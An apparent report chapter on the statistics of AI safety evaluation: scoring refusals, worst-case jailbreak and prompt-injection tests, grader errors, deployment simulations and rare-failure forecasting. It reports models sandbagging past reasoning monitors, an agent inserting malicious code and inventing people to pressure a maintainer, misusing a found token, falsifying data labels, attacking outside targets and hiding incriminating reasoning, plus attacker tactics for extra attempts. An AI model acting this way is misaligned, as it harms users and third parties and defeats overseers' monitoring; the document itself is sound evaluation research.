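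An evaluator can deal with refusals in three ways. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. Treating refusals as failures gives a score of 50%. Leaving them out gives 50/70, or 71%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. Counting them as successes gives 80%, the highest score the model could have achieved by answering everything. This is the cautious figure for ruling out danger, but the method becomes uninformative when refusals are frequent, because a model that refuses 74% of tasks would score 74% even if it failed all the rest.

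Removing refusals, where possible, is better than adjusting for them. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing a version of the model trained to be as helpful as possible, so that it would not refuse harmful tasks. OpenAI likewise measured GPT-6 Astra's highest cyber scores without the safeguards in the public product, according to noze. Where refusals might remain, the evaluator can at least count them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an unreleased OpenAI model on 322 questions about practical virology and reported a score of 52.0% and no refusals, so all three ways of scoring give the same result.

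A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did so unpredictably, repeated attempts would help reveal the ability. A model that deliberately failed 90% of its attempts and succeeded on half of the rest would have a success rate of 5%, and 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of including at least one success. If it deliberately failed every time, all 50 attempts would fail, and the evaluator would have no reason to expect a different result from another attempt.

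So far, the evidence that models can sandbag undetected comes mainly from tests in which researchers asked them to. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company found no sandbagging. That is some reassurance about how the model usually behaves, but the monitoring may have missed some cases.

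## Counting the worst attempt when someone is attacking the model

A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests is well protected against someone who asks once, but someone who can ask 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The attacker keeps that answer and ignores the refusals, while an average refusal rate counts each refusal as much as the one failure.

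Attackers can also learn which phrasings work. Suppose a model always refuses 98 of 100 phrasings of a request and always answers the other two, so its average refusal rate is 98%. An attacker who tries 50 of them at random has a 75% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it indefinitely.

A scenario here is a task and the harmful result the attacker wants. As in other tests of safe behaviour, the cautious measure is the share of scenarios in which the model stays safe on every attempt. This equals one minus the attack success rate for the same number of attempts.

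### Worst-case scoring of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used this measure for GPT-6 Astra in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model that would normally refuse. Automated attackers, derived from OpenAI's internal efforts to break its own models, talk to the model over several turns and adjust their strategy based on its answers. An answer is unsafe if it could meaningfully help someone carry out the harmful request. When the attackers get n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe answers in all n. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training.

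For another jailbreak test, OpenAI reports an average, the share of a fixed set of prompts that the model refuses. Attacker models wrote these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score badly. That makes the comparison with Astra hard to interpret, because prompts written to beat one model usually work less well on another, even if the other is no safer overall. The multi-turn attackers largely avoid this problem by adapting to the model they are attacking.

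Both tests leave out the public product's outer safeguards, such as classifiers that screen for harmful requests, which a real attacker would also have to get past.

OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys them as if they came from the user. In the internal test, the average share of queries on which the model resisted such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Even at the higher rate, a model would fail at least once in 330 queries about half the time, if every query carried the same risk.

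The external prompt-injection test accounts for repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for attacking AI systems in tests, supplied 1,810 attacks designed to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of the same benchmark, with 1,130 attacks. On that version, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts was 20.0%, compared with 27.0% on the later one. The model and the number of attempts are the same, so the difference probably comes mainly from the choice of attacks. Opus 5's 2.0% is therefore not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards.

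### From one attempt to two hundred

The risk can grow much faster with repeated attempts than it did for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. An automated attacker called Shade, also from Gray Swan, gets 200 attempts at each goal and refines its attack as it goes. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and within 200 attempts the attacker reached 78.6% of its goals. Safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

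The table compares the measured results with those expected if attempts were independent and every scenario had the average success rate. All the models used extended thinking, a setting in which they reason at length before acting.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempt budget | Measured | Expected at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
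| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | 57.1% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured figure is lower than the expected one in every row. For Opus 5 the gap is small, but rounding can't explain it, because even a true rate of 0.15% per attempt would give 2.2% over 15 attempts. The attacker learning from failures can't explain the gap either, because that should make later attempts more successful and push the measured figures above the expected ones.

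The formula overshoots here, as it did with pass@k on ordinary tasks, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. All the computer-use percentages at 200 attempts are multiples of one-fourteenth, and Anthropic later described the test as having 14 scenarios, so 78.6% presumably means that attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios and Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the other three. If every scenario had a success rate of 17.8%, the chance of all 200 attempts failing in even one of them would have been negligible.

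The results for Opus 5 show this concentration more directly, because Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all in one scenario. The attacker's success rate in that scenario was therefore about 7.5%, so an attacker would need about 13 attempts on average to succeed. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level.

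In the coding test, the attacker succeeded on almost the same share of attempts, 0.56%, but broke 13 of 40 scenarios. That is 33% of the scenarios, compared with 7% in the other test, although Opus 5 would seem equally safe in both settings judging by the average rates alone. Putting those rates into the formula would predict that 200 attempts break about two-thirds of the scenarios in each setting, far more than were measured. A company choosing where to let the agent work would learn more from the number of broken scenarios than from either average.

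However, allowing many attempts can hide progress. In the computer-use test, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both had an attack success rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts, but the rate for a single attempt fell from 28.0% to 17.8% with the newer model. An attacker with only one or two tries would succeed less often against Opus 4.6.

A safeguard can improve one of the two measures and worsen the other. Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect what an agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the coding test of Mythos 5, adding probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. For Opus 5, the probes improved both measures, cutting successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% and broken scenarios from 13 to 4.

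Two hundred attempts also prove little if the attacker is weak. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had an attack success rate of 0% after 200 attempts by an older version of the computer-use attacker. That attacker no longer distinguished between models, so Anthropic had Gray Swan supply a stronger one, and the rate rose to 78.6%.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible but that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected that the paper behind the first claim concerns jailbreaks, and that other model designs might be able to separate trusted from untrusted text. The figures support the claim about specific cases. Attackers with fifteen attempts against Opus 5 succeeded less often (2.0%) than attackers with one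 attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%).

### Asking the same question again

Extra attempts can help even an unskilled attacker. A model's answers vary at random, so sending the same harmful request again sometimes gets the model to comply.

Larsen, whose study of 876 harmful requests is discussed earlier, concludes that testing each request once misclassifies 7.6% of them. The figure is for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Larsen treats the most common of 20 verdicts as correct, so the figure doesn't account for the rare harmful answers an attacker looks for.

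Larsen also estimates how many queries an attacker would need. Across the four models, 454 combinations of request and model, or 13% of the total, produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. For these combinations, the median expected number of queries was two, so in at least half of them the model complied about half the time or more. In 69% of them, the model complied within five queries.

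Requests for copyrighted text had a compliance rate of 45.9%, so these cases probably include many of them, and the ease of success doesn't carry over to the most dangerous requests. The selection also favours easy cases. If a model complies with a request once in 100 attempts, 20 answers will usually contain no compliance, and the request won't be among the 454. Sampling more answers per request would raise the share of successful requests above 13%, but it would also raise the median number of queries.

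*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 requests from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH. With three answers per request at temperature 0, 81.7% of request-model pairs showed no failures. Broadwater then sent the models the same requests 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Requests that had looked safe often produced occasional failures, as expected, since three attempts at a request with a 5% failure rate show no failure 86% of the time. Most estimates stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers. Models with similar scores on three answers turned out to have failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

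Broadwater says that small samples systematically underestimate the probability of failure. This is true of the chance of at least one failure under repeated use, but not of the per-attempt failure rate, because the average of three independent answers is noisy but doesn't tend to be too low. The study counts both harmful and incoherent answers as failures. A developer would want to fix both, but an attacker gains nothing from an incoherent answer.

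### The grader's mistakes

The main objection to counting the worst attempt is the one raised earlier, that a grader's false alarms add up over repeated attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how large this effect can be. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model, 100 times each. They didn't disguise or reword the requests. The share of requests with at least one successful answer depended on how they graded the answers:

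| Grading method | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model following written criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as an apology. Every set of 100 answers to the same request included at least one without such a phrase. Some of these answers were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

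The language model did much better, but its results show how few errors are needed to inflate the count. If the informal check was right, 21 of the 50 requests had a genuine success, and the model wrongly counted four of the other 29 as successes. A false alarm rate of only 0.15% per answer would be enough to do that over 100 answers per request. Someone who validated this grader on a few hundred single answers might not see any false alarms.

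That calculation assumes the manual check is correct, which it may not be. Nguyen and colleagues call it an informal observation based on one author's subjective judgement. They also note that graders can disagree without either being wrong, because they define success differently. An answer that describes a crime in general terms may count as harmful under one definition and useless under another.

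Even the lowest figure supports repeated testing. When the same study tested one answer per request, none of the three automatic methods succeeded against this model. After 100 tries, the model gave a harmful answer to roughly two in five requests, a serious failure that the single test had missed. The objection is therefore a reason to check the grader, but not to go back to one attempt.

Missed successes matter much less than false alarms under this kind of scoring. Suppose that ten of 100 answers are harmful and the grader misses half of the harmful answers it sees. The chance that it misses all ten is about one in a thousand, so the request will almost certainly still count as a success for the attacker. With an average, the same grader would halve the reported attack success rate. A grader for worst-case tests should therefore avoid false alarms above all, unless successes are so rare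 that missing one could change the result.

One remedy is to check every apparent success again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which studied attacks on three Anthropic models across 7,826 harmful aims, had five other models judge each apparent success and counted it only if at least four agreed. If each judge wrongly accepted 1% of harmless answers independently of the others, four would almost never accept the same one. But language models can make the same mistakes, so when one judge wrongly accepts an answer, the others are more likely to accept it too. The second check also can't recover successes that the first one missed.

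Prompt-injection tests have an advantage here because a program can often check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a file to the wrong address. Anthropic uses such a program in its browser tests. These tests can still contain errors. Anthropic and Gray Swan found and corrected grading problems in another outside benchmark, which changed some of Anthropic's previously published results.

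The grading method can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight jailbreak methods on three small models. The method that ranked first by keyword matching, with a success rate of 96.0%, ranked last when the language model graded the answers, with 2.7%. A person read 50 of the answers that one model gave to this attack and found that 31 only restated the request.

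The attempt budget had a similar effect on two of the other methods. One method's success rate rose from 32% to 66% when the researchers allowed five answers per request instead of one. The other's fell from 64% to 16% when they cut its five parallel searches to one. Either change alone reversed the order of the two methods, so the original ranking partly reflected how many chances each one got. Cutting the searches also reduced the second method's variety, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole fall.

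### How many tries an attacker gets

A test with 200 attempts is only realistic if an attacker can make 200 attempts. Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and every attempt increases the risk that someone will notice.

The formula in the section on dangerous capabilities for attempts that can end in detection also applies to attacks on a model. Suppose that a harmful request succeeds on 1% of attempts, and that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker will make about nine attempts on average before succeeding or losing the account, and has a 9% chance of success. If the request succeeded on 18% of attempts, the same monitoring would leave a 69% chance of success. Blocking accounts therefore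 works best when the model is already hard to attack.

Monitoring can also make later attempts less likely to succeed. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. The attempts are then no longer independent, and their success rate is no longer fixed, so a test that gives an anonymous attacker 100 equal chances will overstate the risk from someone who makes all 100 attempts from one account.

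But attackers have ways to get more tries. In the 1% example, someone with ten accounts would have a 62% chance of success if the company didn't connect them. An attacker can also practise on a different model, where the target's developer can't see the failures. Gray Swan chose the attacks in its benchmark partly because they worked on several models. The attacker in the Opus 5 coding test had trained on earlier models, and it still broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. Someone who downloads an open model, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues tested, doesn't need an account and can repeat a request as often as their computer can run it.

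The number of attempts that matters also depends on which safeguards the attacker has to defeat. In the browser test, attackers with ten attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and in 11 against Opus 5 when the models had no added safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both what the agent reads and what it is about to do, all 1,290 attempts against each model failed. That result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.23% if every attempt had the same chance of success.

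Prompt injection is also the attack that closing accounts does least to prevent, because the attacker can put instructions on a public web page and wait for other people's agents to read them. Every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt, even if each agent reads it only once. The number of agents captured then depends on that attack's average success rate. At 0.23%, the attacker would capture about 23 of every 10,000 agents that read the page.

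## Average rates and rare failures when no one is attacking

An AI agent can do harm even when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. A coding agent may delete files that the user wanted to keep, use a password it happened to find, or report that a program passed tests the agent never ran. Ordinary users don't repeat a request until the model misbehaves, so the relevant number is the volume of use rather than an attacker's attempt budget. For a popular model, that volume can reach billions of requests.

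### The expected number of incidents

If a model handles Q requests and fails on each with an average probability p, then

expected failures = Q × p.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to forecast incidents from test results. The formula is the main argument for reporting the mean, because the forecast depends on nothing else about the model's behaviour. Over a million tasks, a model with a 0.1% risk of failing on every task will fail about 1,000 times, and so will a model that always fails on one task in a thousand and never on the rest. The formula holds even if failures come in bursts, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the events are independent.

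A company that has to correct each mistake by hand needs this number, which pass@k and pass^k can't supply.

The forecast is only as accurate as the failure rate used to calculate it. If a broader definition of failure doubles the measured rate, it also doubles the predicted number of incidents, so the paper calculates that number separately for each definition.

### When one incident is too many

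Multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures, which is a useful measure when harms add up. When a single failure could be irreversible, the probability of at least one matters more. For Q independent requests that each fail with probability p, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)^Q. When p is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−Qp), so it depends on the expected number of failures, Qp, but is not proportional to it.

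| Expected incidents | Chance of at least one | Chance if the rate is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

When the expected number of incidents is well below one, it nearly equals the chance of at least one incident, so halving the rate almost halves that chance. When the expected number is ten, halving the rate prevents five incidents on average but hardly changes the chance that at least one will occur. A developer that must avoid even one incident therefore has to keep the expected number no higher than in the table's top row. To keep the chance below 1% over a billion tasks, the rate must be below about one in 100 billion.

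The events in AISI's *Incident Report* show what such an incident might look like. In the most serious of the unauthorised actions mentioned earlier, from July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but considers the margin narrow in several cases because avoiding harm depended on someone being vigilant. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have harmed the people who installed it, even if the average rate of such behaviour was low.

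The same incident shows that failures may not be independent, as the formula assumes. Two of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must have acted without authorisation in nine of its 43 runs. But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent also left public messages for other agents working on the challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so one failure made others more likely. When failures cluster like this, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate, but an incident is likely to involve more than one harmful action.

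### 54,218 simulated coding tasks

OpenAI simulated ordinary work to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would misbehave. It took past conversations in which its employees had given tasks to Codex, its coding agent, removed the last turn of each, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor rated the result from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. A rating of 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

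Over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If these rates carried over to real use, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags with Astra and 1,350 with Sol. Allowing for chance, Astra's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 430 to 880. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the models, since two equally risky models would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a thousand.

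Because each model attempted each task only once, the result doesn't show how consistently a model behaves on a given task. Astra may have 34 tasks on which it always misbehaves, or 3,400 on which it misbehaves one time in a hundred. Either would produce about 34 flags in a single pass. With ten attempts per task, the number of tasks flagged at least once would stay at 34 in the first case but rise to about 325 in the second. Single attempts are a strength for estimating the mean, though, because the budget went to more tasks instead of more attempts at each.

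OpenAI gives several reasons why the rate may not hold outside the test. It treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers give Codex different work. The test included only tasks whose files and conversation OpenAI could reconstruct. The simulated tools were also imperfect. A judge model asked to pick the original from two continuations chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

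Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could also have come from the monitor missing a larger share of the misbehaviour. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading each model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, describes a model that misbehaves less often but gets better at hiding it as "exactly the scary combination".

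Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, an increase that can't be seen in the lower total. Milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. That would still be about 136,000 per million tasks, so a rate of "misalignment flags" means little without the severity.

### How earlier simulations turned out

Unlike most safety tests, a deployment simulation produces a forecast that the developer can check after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made and checked such forecasts for earlier OpenAI models in ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, and compared the forecasts with the rates in real conversations.

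Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The least accurate was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An error of that size would raise Astra's 630 flags per million to about 13,000.

Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, their worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, but an agent that uses many tools is harder to simulate than a chatbot.

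Overall, the simulation worked about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when behaviour had changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Across several releases, the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts for 13 such changes. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the usual tests in 7. A developer can therefore put more trust in the finding that Astra's serious flags fell than in the exact rate of 0.063%.

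### What a count of zero can rule out

Neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at severity 4, which the monitor reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. To see what a zero like this can rule out, suppose that a model has a failure rate p and makes n independent attempts. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

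(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, an evaluator would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures in n runs.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest compatible rate | Failures per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
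| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |

A model with no failures in 500 attempts could therefore still fail on thousands of tasks per million. Even with no severity-4 flags in 54,218 tasks, the true rate of severity-4 events could still be 55 per million, assuming the monitor would have caught every one. Confirming the rate of one in 100 billion mentioned above would take 300 billion attempts without a failure.

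OpenAI reported that in simulated office work, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, and in 0.3% with the policy. Telling the agent to ask more often is unlikely to cause disruption, so the 0.0% was probably a low rate that happened to produce no cases.

Finding a rare behaviour can take more than a thousand runs. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss the behaviour 84% of the time (0.9983^100), and Apollo would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were more than enough to find the behaviour in that model.

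Apollo also made 20,000 control runs, in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models. Astra falsified data in none of them. At the earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34, so luck can't explain the difference. By the rule of three, the rate in the control runs was at most 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation. Samples this large made it possible to measure how a change in the prompt affected an already rare behaviour.

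### Averages that hide a bad cluster

The wording of the task made an even larger difference in one of AISI's tests, which OpenAI also reports. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When AISI edited the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

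Pooling the two sets gives 62 in 999, or 6.2%, which is not the rate for either kind of prompt. The average depends on how many prompts of each kind the evaluator included. If only 5% of the prompts had left the question open, the average would have been about 1%, and readers could not have told from it that the model misbehaved on one in eight of those prompts. An average correctly predicts the number of incidents only if the test has the same mix of prompts as real use. Separate rates can be reweighted when the mix changes, and here users can also see from them how to avoid most of the problem.

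With explicit instructions, the failure still occurred in two of 500 attempts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. At the measured rate of 0.4%, an evaluator who made only 100 attempts would have seen no failures about two-thirds of the time.

A model can improve on average while getting worse in one kind of situation. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In everyday coding, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. These findings are consistent because few everyday tasks resemble an almost impossible hacking challenge with internet access left on. The real incident at AISI arose in conditions similar to that challenge, so a developer that looked only at the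 everyday average would miss the setting in which agents have already targeted real people.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

An evaluator who can't run millions of attempts may still be able to learn from the ones that nearly failed. Jones and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that any one answer will show the bad behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular sentence or a choice between two options, the evaluator can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator has to sample many answers to each query. Either method may show that a query is riskier than others even though it has never produced a bad answer.

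The method uses only the ten riskiest queries in the sample. It converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plots each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points for the highest scores often lie close to a straight line. Extending that line gives a forecast of how risky the riskiest query would be in a much larger set.

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest risk by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer (10^−6) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a risk of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. An evaluator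 who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

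Some of the misses must have been very large. The average error over the wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000.

The researchers also tried the method with no attacker involved. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that set the model up as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a bad tendency, such as avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer would most need a forecast for questions where no prompt in the sample had raised that probability above 50%, and on those the average error was 14 points. A model's choice between two options may also not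 match what it does when it works freely.

A later test was less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. An offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, but it is worrying that the forecasts were consistently too low.

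Schwarzer and Niekum explain how such errors can arise. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. If these rare prompts differ in kind from the rest, the riskiest prompts in the test provide no information about them, and the line describes only the common kinds. The forecast can also be too low because risk rises faster among the rarest prompts than it did in the sample, which bends the line.

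To fix this, they train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the forecast's squared error to about a third of what it had been. They warn that a model could learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by moving the bad behaviour to later in its answer, so they suggest checking the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

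An evaluator can also make failures more frequent during the test and then correct for this in the estimate. Angell and colleagues sample answers from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers without a failure only rule out rates above 0.6%. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do without a second model. They start many answers with the original model and periodically shift effort towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure.

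Both methods require fewer samples, but neither can reveal a kind of request that the evaluator didn't think to include. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This matters more for an agent with access to real systems than for a chatbot whose answers are only saved to a file.

### When the model recognises the test

More attempts reduce the error due to chance, but they don't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, recognises nine tests out of ten, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The measured rate will settle at 0.1%, and a larger sample will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. If the model recognises every test, it can pass a million runs in a row. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below three in a million,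 but that bound would apply only to tests, not to ordinary tasks.

Models can recognise many tests. AISI found that all the models in one of its studies could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from each of several standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider the possibility otherwise, or act on it. Still, in one group of tests for scheming, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

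Building tests from real conversations reduces the problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The simulation of Astra's coding work was less successful, judging by how often OpenAI found reasoning that mentioned a test. When OpenAI excluded every task on which Astra or Sol had mentioned one, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that awareness of being tested didn't cause the difference, though the check misses cases in which a model recognized a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

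Recognising a test may also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking simulations, Astra often considered whether the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly noticed mistakes in it. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they weren't real, the 60 attacks in 499 samples would be much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this was the case. It notes that in past incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated is not much of a safeguard.

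Differences between models can mislead for a related reason. Anthropic cautions that when one model fails more often than another in its audits, the auditors may not have found the version of the scenario that would make the other model fail. Repeating the same scenario wouldn't correct this, because every run would use the same version.

Apollo was similarly cautious about its own tests. It had only three days to test Astra, and the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of these limits, Apollo believes that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", even though it ran the labelling task 30,000 times.

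## What a report must state for its number to mean something

OpenAI published Apollo's doubts next to its figures, along with the number of runs, so readers can judge how far to trust them. A threshold needs the same kind of detail. Suppose a company promises stronger protections once its model reaches 50% on a particular hacking task. If 50% means the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, the model needs to succeed in only 6.7% of attempts, because 1 − 0.933^10 is 0.5. If it means the average success rate, the model needs to succeed in 50% of attempts, and if it means the chance that all ten attempts succeed, 93.3%. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten, so readers can't tell whether it has reached the threshold without knowing which measure the company meant.

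Safety standards are just as ambiguous. To meet a standard of 95% safe conduct over ten attempts, a model must act safely in 99.5% of individual attempts if all ten have to be safe, but in only 26% if one safe attempt is enough.

When an evaluation has more than one task, naming the measure is not enough to establish what the threshold means. A model could reach a pass@10 of 50% by succeeding in 6.7% of attempts at every task, or by always succeeding on half of the tasks and never on the rest.

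### Caution in the measure or in the decision

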